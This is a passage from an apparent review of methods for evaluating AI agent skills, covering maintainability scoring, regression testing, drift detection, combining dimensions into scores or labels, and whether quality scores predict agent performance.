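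The judge could detect the duplicated spending limit, but not that a month-end skill outside the package looks for the heading "Totals by category" in report.md. An author who renames that heading could break the month-end skill. Maintainability also depends on which change comes next, so the grade is a forecast. A skill may be easy to update for a new spending limit but hard to update for a new spreadsheet layout. SkillNet's human annotators agreed closely with the judge, but they graded the skills without trying to edit them.

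SkillNet's relation graph can supply some of the missing information. Liang and colleagues use four main relations between skills:

| Relation | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| similar_to | Two skills do much the same job | The expense skill and a travel-claims skill |
| belong_to | A skill is one part of a larger workflow | The expense skill within a month-end skill |
| compose_with | Agents often use the skills together, with one supplying the other's input | A receipt reader that fills in the expense spreadsheet |
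| depend_on | A skill can't run without another | The expense skill and one that logs in to the accounting system |

Software proposes possible links between skills based on similar text, stated dependencies and past runs, and a language model helps infer the final ones. Before changing the expense skill, its author could look up which skills to retest. But a link doesn't show which heading or column two skills share, and a missed dependency looks the same as no dependency.

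### SkillOps and the health of a library

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, describe each skill in more detail, as a contract with five parts: preconditions, the operation itself, the type of output, a validator that checks the output, and known ways to fail. Their graph also records whether one skill's output has the type that the next skill needs. SkillOps then scores every skill on five measures. The values for the expense skill are invented:

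| Measure | Definition | Expense skill | Counts toward health as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Share of recent task calls that used the skill successfully | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Redundancy | Relative size of the largest group of equivalent skills it belongs to | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Compatibility | Share of its dependency links with matching data types | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure risk | Share of its runs that fail | 0.2 | 0.8 |
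| Validation gap | 1 if it has no validator, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the expense skill's health is 3.0 / 5, or 0.6. Adding a validator would raise it to 0.8, even if the validator only checked that report.md exists. None of the five measures reflects how hard the skill is to edit. The library's health is the average over all its skills.

The maintenance pass has six steps:

1. SkillOps measures how far the library's health has changed, and stops if the change is below a threshold.
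2. It scores each skill on the five measures and combines them into a risk score.
3. It passes risk along the dependency links. A skill's new risk is (1 - α) × its own risk + α × the highest risk among the skills that supply its inputs. With α = 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.2 and a supplier at 0.8 moves to 0.5.
4. It merges redundant skills.
5. It repairs skills with a high failure rate or risk, retires little-used skills that have a duplicate, and adds missing validators.
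6. It adds an adapter, a small converter, wherever one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input.

The released version does nearly all of this with simple rules. It finds duplicates by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and it repairs a skill by copying missing scripts or reference files from a duplicate that still has them. A pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and at most nine calls to a language model. But if the expense script has an outdated column name and no other skill has the same text, SkillOps has no duplicate to copy from.

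### What the 79.5% on ALFWorld measures

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with three different samples of 200 skills. SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best baseline, a planner that uses GPT-4o-mini to choose skills. A task counts as a success only if the planned actions exactly match an annotated sequence, so a different plan that would also work counts as a failure.

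Most of the score comes from SkillOps's own planner, without which success falls to 15.7%. Removing the maintenance pass lowers success only to 71.9%, which suggests that maintenance adds 7.6 points. That gain is hard to interpret because the paper's description of the data lists no injected defects in libraries of this size. Removing only the adapters cuts success to 13.2%, far below the 71.9% without any maintenance pass. The planner also inserts adapters while it works, so this drop is weak evidence of what maintenance contributes.

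A better estimate of what maintenance itself contributed comes from a test in which seven other agents used the maintained library with their code unchanged. Their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points, or about 1.25 on average.

Differences in the information each method received may explain part of the 8.8-point lead. In a separate test, the baseline GPT-4o-mini planner also reached 79.5% when it received the correct arguments for each task. Without them, the planner scored 70.8% and SkillOps scored 77.3%. Song and colleagues state that every method in the main comparison had these arguments, yet the planner's score there is close to its score without them.

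It is also unclear how much the skills' content mattered. The skills come from SkillsBench, whose contributors wrote them for specialist computer work, not household chores. SkillOps scored 79.5% with all three samples, and stayed near 80% in a stress test that raised the share of degraded skills from 15% to 90%. Song and colleagues interpret this stability as robustness, but it would also be consistent with a planner that makes little use of the skills' content. Either way, nobody had to edit a skill and check what broke, so the 79.5% mostly measures planning.

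### What developers change, and why

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits (saved changes) in 7,776 public GitHub repositories from September 2025 to April 2026. The study included only skills with more than three commits, so its figures describe skills that someone continued to work on.

Even among these, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after creation, and only 4% changed more than 20 times. Of the frequently changed skills, 86.9% came with scripts, extra documents or project files. Successive changes were less than a week apart in 83.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues infer that developers adjust a skill quickly after its first use, until it is stable. That may be right, but the study covers less than eight months, which left little time for long gaps between changes to appear.

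The researchers had a language model label which part changed, how and why in 5,628 of the more active skills. Workflow instructions accounted for 40.0% of the changes, and workflow, knowledge and metadata together accounted for 86.0%. Steps for checking results made up only 4.7%, and steps for recovering from failures 7.1%. About half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked, for instance by filling gaps or making the skill easier for agents to find. The model's labels matched human ones for 82% of change types and 84% of motives, though this check covered only 27 skills.

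Huang and colleagues didn't score the skills before they changed, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on what the scores measure:

| Type of change | Share of changes | Could a maintainability score have anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning the skill with changed tools, formats or knowledge | 17.9% | Rarely; a reader can see the dependency but not when it will change |
| Adding knowledge or extending the workflow | 15.1% | Rarely; a completeness score is more likely to reveal the gap |
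| Simplifying text or removing duplication | 13.1% | Often; the excess is visible in the package |
| Reorganizing the skill's structure | 2.4% | Often; modularity is part of SkillNet's rubric |

On this reading, maintainability scores could have pointed to about 16% of the changes. SkillOps might also catch some alignment problems, but only where one skill's output no longer suits another skill in the library. People may edit a skill often because it is easy to edit, so frequent editing isn't by itself a sign of poor maintainability.

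An author's intention also doesn't reliably predict the effect of a change. Huang and colleagues examined 876 commits meant to improve security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of them, more after 12.5%, and no difference after the rest. Scanners make many mistakes, so some of the skills with unchanged results may be safer. Huang and colleagues recommend testing a skill's behavior before and after each change.

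### Regression tests

A regression test repeats a case that used to work, to check that a change hasn't broken it. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLens*, interviewed five people who create or update skills and found that fixing one case can break others. One interviewee described changing a rule for choosing skills and then having to check whether requests that had worked before now went to a different skill.

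ACES keeps the test cases and any input files in an "evals" folder inside the skill. When a developer proposes a change to the skill, its scripts or its tests, the repository can automatically rerun the tests, starting with the document checks, which use few resources. Each team decides whether a poor result blocks the change or only produces a warning. Teams can also rerun the tests after model updates, as Kevin and colleagues recommend, since a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

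Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a similar tool for skill authors who don't write code. The author supplies test prompts, any files they need and a description of a good result. The tool runs each test in a fresh context and can track the pass rate, time and tokens. Agents can also compare the outputs of two versions of a skill without knowing which version produced which. Anthropic reports that such tests isolated a fault in its own PDF skill, which had trouble placing text on forms without fillable fields. If the model passes the tests without the skill, the skill may no longer be needed. Anthropic makes both the tool and the models, and it gives no figures for how many regressions the tests catch.

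#### A renamed column

Suppose the finance system renames the "amount" column in its spreadsheets to "gross_amount". Step 1 of the expense skill requires an "amount" column, and the script reads that column. An agent might stop at step 1, run the script and get an error, or guess which column to use. If the spreadsheet also has a "net_amount" column, a wrong guess could produce a tidy report with the wrong totals.

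Two test spreadsheets could hold the same claims under the old and new column names, with a verifier that checks for the same correct total. If the agent follows the instructions and doesn't improvise, the results would be:

| Version of the skill | Old spreadsheet | New spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Fail |
| New name in SKILL.md only | Fail at step 1 | Fail in the script |
| New name in SKILL.md and the script | Fail at step 1 | Pass |
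| SKILL.md and the script accept either name | Pass | Pass |

Testing with the new spreadsheet reveals the half-finished repair in the second row, and testing with the old one reveals the loss of backward compatibility in the third row. That loss matters if employees still need to process last year's claims.

If the test folder contained only the old spreadsheet, the original skill would keep passing its tests after the finance system changed. Rerunning tests after edits and model updates doesn't catch changes like this unless someone also updates the test files or takes them from the live system.

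Tests can also fail by chance. If a skill has ten tests and each passes 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails even when nothing has changed. A developer should repeat a failed test several times before blaming the latest edit.

### What a direct measure would need

Jiang and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that few systems looked for outside changes before they caused failures. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool that does this, SkillGuard, and a benchmark, DriftBench. The benchmark has 174 generated changes and 107 real ones, including new software versions and moved web addresses. It also has 599 cases in which nothing the skill relies on has changed.

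SkillGuard first identifies which details a skill depends on. For example, a version number may matter in an installation command but not in a comment. With the strongest model tested, SkillGuard found 76% of the known changes, and it raised no false alarms in the 599 control cases.

Fan and colleagues also tested repairs. A language model told only that a skill was out of date fixed it on the first attempt in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when it was also told which assumption had failed. For simple substitutions, a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill document and the old one didn't. Under this rule, the best version of the expense skill would fail because it still accepts "amount", and the version with a broken script could pass.

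The rise from 10% to 78% shows the value of a good diagnosis, but it doesn't show which skills are easier to maintain. To find that out, researchers would have to make the same kinds of change to many skills and keep the repair method constant:

1. Choose realistic changes in advance, such as a renamed column, a new spending limit or a request for totals by employee.
2. Run the tests for each skill, and for the skills that depend on it, several times to establish how often they normally fail.
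3. Make the change, then have the same agent or comparable developers repair each skill. Record the time, tokens, attempts and number of files edited.
4. Run all the tests again and count the cases that passed before but now fail.

If 20 cases passed reliably before a repair and three of them consistently fail after it, the breakage rate is 15%. Researchers should report this rate separately from repair effort, because a careless repair can be quick and still break other cases.

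Yan and colleagues measured the human effort of diagnosing and revising skills. They gave 20 people either SkillLens, their tool for this work, or a baseline system, and recorded completion time, workload and confidence. SkillLens was less demanding to use than the baseline. A study of maintainability would instead give everyone the same tool and vary the skills, to test whether skills that SkillNet grades Good take less work to repair than those it grades Average.

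## Combining dimensions into one score or label

A skill can do well on one dimension and badly on another, but whoever is choosing a skill has to make a single decision: install it or not. Evaluation frameworks use three designs to help with that decision, often in combination:

- A weighted average multiplies each dimension's score by a weight and adds up the results.
- A gate sets a minimum for a dimension and rejects any skill below it.
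- A profile lists the dimensions side by side and gives no total.

The designs differ in whether one quality can offset another, and at what rate. In a weighted average, a gain in any quality can offset a loss in any other, at a rate set by the weights. If usefulness counts for 60% and safety for 40%, a gain of 0.2 in usefulness offsets a loss of 0.3 in safety. With a gate, nothing can offset a score below a set minimum. A profile sets no rate, so readers have to weigh the qualities themselves, though they may know what matters for the job.

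SkillAudit reports a profile, and *SkillTester* (2026) also publishes usefulness and security as separate scores, although each of these can itself be an average.

### Two invented skills

Suppose a finance department is choosing between two skills for expense reports. QuickClaims gets nearly every report right but uploads the claims to an outside server. It scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for safety. SteadyClaims keeps the data on the employee's computer but often leaves the report unfinished. It scores 0.5 for usefulness and 0.9 for safety.

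| Weight on usefulness | Weight on safety | QuickClaims | SteadyClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.60 | **0.74** |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | **0.70** |
| 60% | 40% | **0.70** | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | **0.75** | 0.62 |

The order flips when usefulness counts for about 56% of the combined score. Choosing a weight of 50% or 60% therefore decides which skill comes first, though few people could justify one over the other. At 70%, QuickClaims would stay ahead even with a safety score of zero, by 0.63 to 0.62.

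A safety gate with a minimum of 0.7 rules out QuickClaims whatever the weights are. The department still has to choose the minimum, and it may not want SteadyClaims either. If it also required at least 0.6 for usefulness, neither skill would pass.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with the same problem in another field, describes a compromise called the geometric mean. It multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight:

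score = product of ((dimension score + ε) / (1 + ε)) ^ weight

The small number ε stops a single zero from making the whole score zero. This formula penalizes very low scores more than an ordinary average does, but with ε close to zero, it only moves the point where QuickClaims takes the lead from a usefulness weight of 56% to about 58%. The total also depends on ε. If QuickClaims had a safety score of zero and usefulness counted for 70%, its total would be 0.23 with an ε of 0.01 and 0.46 with an ε of 0.1. The paper recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and using any total only as a secondary summary, below the separate scores and the gates.

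### Gates combined with averages

Many frameworks apply pass/fail checks first and then average the scores of whatever passes. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an agent that programs a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would collide with something, however closely the finished part matches the design. Hou and colleagues put two veto checks ahead of MedSkillAudit's weighted score. A medical skill that fails either check gets a "Reject" label, whatever its score.

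Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCorpus*, add a penalty between the average and the gate. Their library holds 96,401 public skills, and an LLM judge gives each one three scores. "Utility" is the quality of the description, "robustness" is the quality of the instructions and how well they match the description, and safety covers harmful content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content score is:

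0.50 × utility + 0.35 × robustness + 0.15 × safety

A safety score between 0.3 and 0.7 multiplies the weighted average by 0.5 + 0.5 × (safety - 0.3) / 0.4. A skill with perfect utility and robustness then scores 0.955 at a safety of 0.7 but 0.448 at 0.3. Without this penalty, it would score 0.895 at 0.3, so safety affects the score far more in this range than its 15% weight suggests.

A skill that scores below 0.3 is excluded. The judge can also exclude a skill by raising any of five flags, such as prompt injection or unsafe execution. These gates and a check for known malware patterns together removed 915 of about 101,000 skills. Sending data to an outsider is not one of the five flags, so QuickClaims's upload would lower its safety score but might not exclude it. Wang and colleagues reserve the flags for faults that make a skill unsafe to distribute even if users run it in a sandbox.

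The final score gives 15% weight to the skill's source and adds 0.05 if the package includes scripts. Above the penalty range, raising safety from 0.7 to 1.0 adds only 0.038, which is less than the bonus for including scripts.

### How distinct the dimensions are

Weights matter most when skills that score well on one dimension tend to score poorly on another. If useful skills were nearly always safe as well, almost any weights would rank them in the same order.

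Usefulness and safety appear to be nearly unrelated. For the 226 public skills in SkillAudit, *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.111 between gain and safety with GPT-5.4 in Codex (95% interval about -0.02 to 0.24). The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because 128 of the skills share the top safety score and each gain comes from at most three pairs of runs.

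Sun and colleagues compared SkillCT's nine dimensions using rank correlation. Some dimensions are correlated, such as structural completeness and description-content consistency. Cross-model robustness is also correlated with stability under rewording, partly because both formulas compare planned steps and tools. But neither correlates much with how models handle out-of-scope requests. Description-content consistency is also largely independent of whether the skill's actions serve its stated goal.

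SkillCorpus has the following correlations:

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Utility (description) and robustness (instructions) | 0.59 |
| Robustness and safety | 0.30 |
| Utility and safety | 0.15 |

Even the two most closely related scores can differ widely. In 2.85% of the skills, or about 2,700, the description scores at least 8 out of 10 and the instructions score 4 or less. An agent could choose such a skill for its description and then get poor guidance from it. A skill that scored 9 for its description, 3 for its instructions and 9 for safety would have a content score of 0.69, almost exactly the library's average of 0.685.

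One LLM judge gave all three scores, using a prompt with instructions to keep description and instructions apart, and nobody compared its scores with human scores. Removing the least safe skills beforehand may also have weakened the correlations with safety. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that the three scores measure separate qualities.

In *SkillVetBench* (2026), by contrast, the ratings of malicious skills tend to rise together, so moderate changes to the weights barely affect the ranking. The paper's risk score combines five ratings from 0 to 3, including how far an attack could spread and how hard the damage would be to undo. Three ratings have a weight of 2 and two have a weight of 1.5. One skill with ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 3 scores 8.0 out of 10 with either these weights or equal ones. This is a weak test, since the original weights are nearly equal.

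### What an average hides

SkillCT's overall score varies little across the 4,098 skills, but some individual dimensions vary much more. The overall score has a mean of 0.801 and a standard deviation of 0.046, and no skill scores below 0.5. Task granularity, which is whether a skill covers a sensible amount of work, has a standard deviation of 0.193. In description-content consistency, 26.2% of the skills score below 0.5.

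The published figures are consistent with the overall score being a plain average of the nine dimensions. Averaging shrinks the differences between skills when each skill is strong on some dimensions and weak on others. The standard deviation of the overall score would be about 0.099 if all nine dimensions rose and fell together, and about 0.037 if they were unrelated. The actual value, 0.046, is close to the unrelated case and implies an average correlation between dimensions of roughly 0.09, with more weight given to the dimensions that vary most.

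A serious fault in one dimension therefore lowers the overall score only slightly. Under SkillCT's rubric, a skill that badly needs splitting up or merging with another scores 0.25 for granularity. If the skill is average in everything else, its overall score is 0.751 instead of 0.801. An author could recover most of the difference by padding the document. For the expense skill, a few empty headings and stock phrases could raise structural completeness from 0.65 to 1, which adds 0.039 to the overall score.

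Whole categories of skills can also rank differently on one dimension than they do overall. Of SkillCT's 14 categories, integration skills have the lowest average granularity score (0.585) but the third-highest overall score (0.833). Operations skills have the lowest overall score (0.743), although their granularity score is slightly above average.

Including a dimension that has little room to improve also lowers the average gain. In August 2026 results for more than 300 of its own skills, NVIDIA reports an average gain of 31 points out of 100 across five dimensions, or 39 points without security. Security rose by only one point because it started at 97. If it had fallen by 50 points instead, the average gain would still have been 21, and a reader who saw only that average would have no reason to worry.

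A judge's single overall grade can hide differences even when no scores are averaged. In *SkillCenter* (2026), a library of generated skills, GPT-5.2 gave each of 114,565 skills a single grade from 1 to 5 covering clarity, accuracy, actionability and evidence. About 82% of them got a 4. Requiring at least a 3 can help filter out the worst skills, removing about 3%, but the grade can't rank the roughly 94,000 skills that share a 4.

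### Blocking and advisory checks at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* describes a process that mixes gates with advice. It has three tiers:

| Tier | What it checks | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validation | File format, license, personal data, hidden characters and security | High-severity findings block it |
| 2. Deduplication | Overlap with skills already in the catalog | Advisory |
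| 3. Live evaluation | Agent runs with and without the skill | The verdict can block it |

A skill's live verdict is "PASS" only if every configured dimension passes with at least one supported agent, so a high score for correctness can't make up for a low one for security. According to NVIDIA's *Reports & Results*, a dimension passes at 0.7 or above, fails below 0.4 and is neutral in between. If a required scanner produces no trustworthy evidence, the overall verdict is "INCOMPLETE", and the report warns against using it to recommend publication.

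A skill can pass the gates even if it does badly with one of the agents its users run. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* also allows authors to keep a high-risk finding if they record why they accept it.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether a skill must improve the agent. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 in every dimension without a skill and 0.82 with it. Every dimension passes, and the publication guide treats the drop of 0.08 as diagnostic information that doesn't override the verdict. The trust-pipeline guide calls a skill "not ready" if it doesn't improve performance, however secure it is. In the results guide, the same drop is neutral in a standalone live evaluation but a failure in the combined report, which has a stricter limit of -0.05.

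NVIDIA's *Gate Your CI* explains how a repository can block a change when the validation command returns an exit code of 1, which means a blocking check failed. But when the command runs all three tiers together, live-evaluation findings never change the exit code, so a team that relies only on that code could accept a skill that makes its agent worse.

### The case for and against simple labels

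Users often decide within seconds whether to install a skill, and many will not read a report with nine scores and a network log. For this reason, SkillAudit's browser extension shows its results on the skill's own page. Even a crude label based on tests is probably better than the star and download counts users would otherwise rely on. A marketplace also has to make a yes-or-no decision about each skill.

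The main objection to a single safety label is that it can't be equally accurate for every user, because agents differ widely in how often they act on the risks that SkillAudit finds. A label also hides the kind of problem. SkillAudit's "Caution" can mean a missing timeout or confirmed data theft.

The same label can mean different things in different audits. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *nemo-evaluator* (2026), an audit of a single skill on the Skills.sh marketplace, labels the skill "Pass" and "SAFE" but lists three low-severity findings: a software download, the running of commands and a possible route for prompt injection. All three may be acceptable for that skill, but SkillAudit gives "Pass" only to skills with no findings.

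Labels also make small differences in score look large. In MedSkillAudit, a score of 85 or above means "Production Ready", 75 to 84 "Limited Release", 60 to 74 "Beta Only" and anything lower "Reject". The two experts who scored the same skills differed by 13.8 points on average, more than the width of the "Limited Release" band.

Gates have this problem too, and their errors add up. If a good skill has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of five independent gates, 23% of good skills will fail at least one. A gate is only as accurate as its test, and several of the security scanners compared earlier would block far more harmless skills than malicious ones.

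A label does less damage when it is used to choose the next step rather than to make the final decision. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same five-part risk score as SkillVetBench, but it runs "Suspicious" skills in a sandbox and labels them "Malicious" only if the run produces concrete evidence of harm. For QuickClaims, that evidence could be a network log of the upload, which the finance department could check for itself.

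## Whether scores predict real performance

Suppose a marketplace lists two expense skills, one with a quality score of 90 and the other with 75. A finance department that installs the higher-scoring skill to get a better agent relies on four premises:

1. The scores reflect a real difference in quality.
2. Skills with higher scores help agents more.
3. The help carries over to the department's own tasks and its own agent.
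4. The agent will find the skill and use it.

An author who edits a skill to raise its score assumes that the same edits make the skill work better. This is separate from the assumption people make when they use scores to choose between skills, and the evidence for it is more encouraging.

### Whether score differences are real

Document scores can be consistent. Han and colleagues scored 1,647 skills with SkillEval, using four language models as scorers, and the results correlated at 0.81 to 0.95. The scores also distinguish strong documents from weak ones. When one of each is picked at random, SkillEval scores the strong one higher about 87% of the time, averaged over six properties. A simpler scorer with 61 structural features did so 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

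Choosing between public skills is harder because most score within a narrow range. In the ACES set of 145 skills, two randomly chosen skills typically differ by about 5.5 points out of 100 on the structural score. The middle half of SkillCT's reference skills score between 0.776 and 0.834 overall. In SkillCorpus, 58.8% of skills score at least 0.7 and 2.8% score below 0.3. A gap as wide as 90 to 75 would be unusual, so users will more often have to decide whether a difference of a few points matters.

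### Document scores and gain in ACES

Kevin and colleagues compared document scores with gain for 62 production skills. The rank correlation was -0.02 for the structural score and -0.03 for the LLM judge's score. The 95% intervals run from about -0.27 to 0.23, so the data fit either no relationship or a weak one in either direction.

Even a correlation of 0.23, the top of that range, would be of little use for choosing a skill. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two random skills would also have the higher gain about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

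The study could have missed a moderate relationship, though. With 62 skills, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.35, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The narrow range of scores also makes a relationship harder to detect. If the correlation were 0.40 among skills whose scores were spread twice as widely, it would fall to about 0.21 within the study's range, and 0.21 is inside the ACES interval. The study included few terrible skills, so we can learn little from the result about the difference between a decent skill and a terrible one.

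The gains are also hard to compare across skills, because each skill has its own tasks, usually written by the skill's author. If the tasks are easy, even a good skill has little room to improve the results. Careful authors may also write both better documents and harder tests, which would lower the correlation.

The gain also depended on the harness, averaging 0.361 in OpenCode, 0.290 in Claude Code, 0.126 in Codex and 0.090 in Terminus-2, though not every skill ran in all four. A skill tested mainly in OpenCode could look better than an equally good one tested mainly in Codex. Variation between repeated runs seems to be a smaller problem. In the 88 combinations of skill and harness with two sets of trials, the median standard deviation of the gain was 0.032.

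Kevin and colleagues conclude that document scores are useful for quick review but not evidence of how a skill performs in use. The null result favors the kind of live testing NVIDIA's own tool provides, so replication by another organization would be valuable.

### SkillCorpus and the fit between skill and task

Wang and colleagues tested SkillCorpus, which EverMind, where several of them work, publishes. Retrieval software chose up to two skills for each task and put them in the agent's prompt. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.5-397B, in the harnesses OpenClaw and Raven. Average scores rose on all three benchmarks:

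| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 87 | Specialist computer tasks | 7.5 |
| GDPVal | 220 | Office and professional work | 1.5 |
| QwenClawBench | 100 | Tasks based on real users' requests | 2.8 |

The composite quality score did not predict which tasks the agents would pass. Its correlation with the pass rate per task was between -0.10 and 0.10 on every benchmark. The safety score alone was positively associated with success on SkillsBench (p = 0.022), but Wang and colleagues say that this result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

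This test is less direct than the one in ACES because it measures the pass rate, not the gain. An agent may pass an easy task with a mediocre skill and fail a hard one with an excellent skill. The retrieval software also uses the quality score when it ranks skills, so agents probably saw few low-scoring ones.

The gain did correlate with the retrieval software's rating of how relevant each skill is to the task, at 0.31 to 0.40 on SkillsBench. The average gain was 2.2 points among tasks with the least relevant skills and 25.1 points among those with the most relevant. The relevance rating was almost unrelated to how often agents passed without a skill, so easier tasks don't explain the pattern. However, all four combinations of model and harness used the same tasks and selected skills, so the four correlations are not independent confirmations.

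A skill's relevance depends on the user's task, so a marketplace can't list it next to the skill's name in advance, as it can a quality score.

Even a relevant skill may not suit the task. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to update an exchange rate in an Excel table embedded in a PowerPoint slide. Without skills, the Raven agent worked out how to unpack the embedded file, change the cell and repack it, and it passed all eight of the verifier's tests. With two well-written Office skills, it followed their instructions for ordinary Excel and PowerPoint files, couldn't replace the embedded table and failed two of the tests.

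In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to match free-text notes about manufacturing defects to a standard list of codes. It passed 15 of 16 tests without skills and all 16 with them, because one skill described how to combine several kinds of evidence and when to leave a note unclassified. Wang and colleagues regard the skills in both cases as well made, but the cases differed in whether the procedure suited the task.

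Filtering the corpus also seemed to help. In a single run with Raven and the larger model, agents passed 22.6% of SkillsBench tasks with the filtered corpus and 14.9% with all 821,000 crawled files, a gap of about seven tasks. This doesn't validate the quality score, because the filters removed duplicates, malformed files, unsafe skills and skills with unsuitable licenses, without setting a minimum overall score.

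### Skill generators ranked in two ways

SkillGenBench, a benchmark for software that writes skills, gives another comparison of document scores with results. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five generators, each with six language models, write skills from code repositories and long documents. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.5 then attempted 187 tasks with the skills. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

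The document score averages six groups of rule checks, which cover the skill's interface, environment setup, links to the source material, procedure, constraints and safety.

| Generator | Document score (0–100) | Code repository tasks solved (%) | Document tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillNet | 59.1 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| SkillCreator | 54.0 | 12.2 | 22.9 |
| EvoSkill | 50.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |
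| Simple prompt | 49.8 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| SkillSeekers | 44.6 | 14.4 | 25.0 |
| No skill | – | 13.8 | 23.4 |

SkillSeekers had the lowest document score and the best results on both kinds of task. SkillNet had the highest document score and the worst results on document tasks. The rank correlation between document score and tasks solved is about -0.2 for code repositories and -0.7 for documents.

These correlations are weak evidence that high scores are harmful. With only five generators, a correlation as strong as -0.7, in either direction, would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also report intervals of about ±5 points around each overall result, wider than most differences between generators.

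The skills also produced little improvement for the scores to predict. SkillSeekers was the only generator with a higher average than using no skill, and its advantage was roughly one task in each group. If almost none of the skills help, no document score can be used to identify which ones help most.

The failures suggest why the document score was uninformative. SkillNet scored 52.9 for environment setup and SkillSeekers 23.2, a larger gap than on any other group of checks. When the agent produced an answer to a code repository task but still failed, software and dependency problems were the cause 53% of the time. A rule can detect that a skill mentions its dependencies, but the program may still crash when the agent runs it.

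### SkillEval's much stronger correlation

Han and colleagues found that skills with higher SkillEval scores tended to improve performance more. They ran each SkillsBench task three times with the skill and three times without, using GPT-5.5 in Codex. They then used a simple linear model to predict a skill's gain from its score on a single property. For five properties, including technical detail and coverage of failures, the predictions correlated with the measured gains at 0.779 to 0.787. At that level, the higher-scoring of two skills would have the larger gain about 78% of the time.

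The mix of skills probably explains part of the contrast with ACES. SkillEval's test included both strong and weak skills, and some of the weak skills in its dataset have deliberate flaws. To make a skill inconsistent, for example, Han and colleagues kept its description but replaced its instructions with those of an unrelated skill, which are unlikely to help an agent much.

A mix of intact and damaged skills can produce a high correlation even if the score is no use for choosing among ordinary skills. If ten intact skills each raise an agent's pass rate by about 40 points and ten damaged ones raise it by almost nothing, a score that only separates the two groups would correlate strongly with gain across all twenty. It might still be unable to rank the ten intact skills, which are the ones a user would seriously consider.

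The five properties differ considerably in how well they separate strong documents from weak ones, yet their correlations with gain are almost identical, so they may all reflect the same general difference between good and bad skills. A model that used all the properties together did worse, at 0.716, which can happen when predictors overlap and the sample is small. Han and colleagues give no sample size alongside these correlations, so their precision is hard to judge.

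Both studies may therefore be right, because a document score could be good at catching seriously deficient skills but poor at ranking acceptable ones. To test this, researchers would need to report SkillEval's correlation separately for the strong skills.

### Revising a skill to raise its score

A correlation across different skills doesn't show what happens when an author improves one of them. A badly written skill for unfamiliar work may help an agent more than a polished skill for work it can already do, but rewriting the badly written skill could still make it better. Differences between tasks can hide the benefit of good writing in a comparison of many skills. Testing one skill before and after a rewrite, on the same tasks, removes those differences.

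Han and colleagues ran such a test on SkillsBench tasks that award partial credit. The average result was 18.6% with the original skills. It rose to 38.3% when a language model revised the skills without seeing their SkillEval scores, and to 48.1% when the model saw the scores for each property. About two-thirds of the improvement came from revision alone.

The remaining 9.8 points are the best evidence that the scores themselves were useful to an author. They don't show that the scores were accurate, because any specific feedback might have led the model to revise more carefully. Having the model revise another group of skills using feedback with shuffled scores would help separate these explanations.

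Sun and colleagues used a revision method called SkillOpt to rewrite skills repeatedly, with a higher overall SkillCT score as the goal. They then compared how two models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performed with the original and revised skills:

| Average | Original skills | Revised skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall SkillCT score | 0.806 | 0.851 |
| Structural completeness | 0.813 | 0.904 |
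| Description-content consistency | 0.564 | 0.730 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 89.6% | 96.0% |
| Execution steps | 7.85 | 6.26 |
| Input tokens | 1,390 | 1,452 |
| Output tokens | 867 | 760 |

The failure rate fell from 10.4% to 4.0%, and the agents took fewer steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the revision adding missing steps and matching descriptions more closely to instructions. Shorter instructions don't explain it, because input tokens rose slightly.

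The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on SkillCT. The experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that asking a model to revise a skill can help a great deal even without a score. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are also two of the four models that SkillCT uses for its dynamic scores, so the revised skills may suit them better than they suit other models.

The largest increase was in description-content consistency, which authors can raise by copying phrases. The revisions probably did more than that, since the agents also improved. Authors who mainly want a higher marketplace ranking might be less careful. If they start padding their documents to raise their scores, the link between scores and agent performance found in these well-meant revisions could disappear.

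### Estimating a score from similar skills

SkillCT's full assessment needs model calls and human judgment, so Sun and colleagues also offer a cheaper way to estimate the scores. It calculates the three document scores directly. For the other six dimensions, it averages the scores of the eight reference skills with the most similar text, giving more weight to closer matches.

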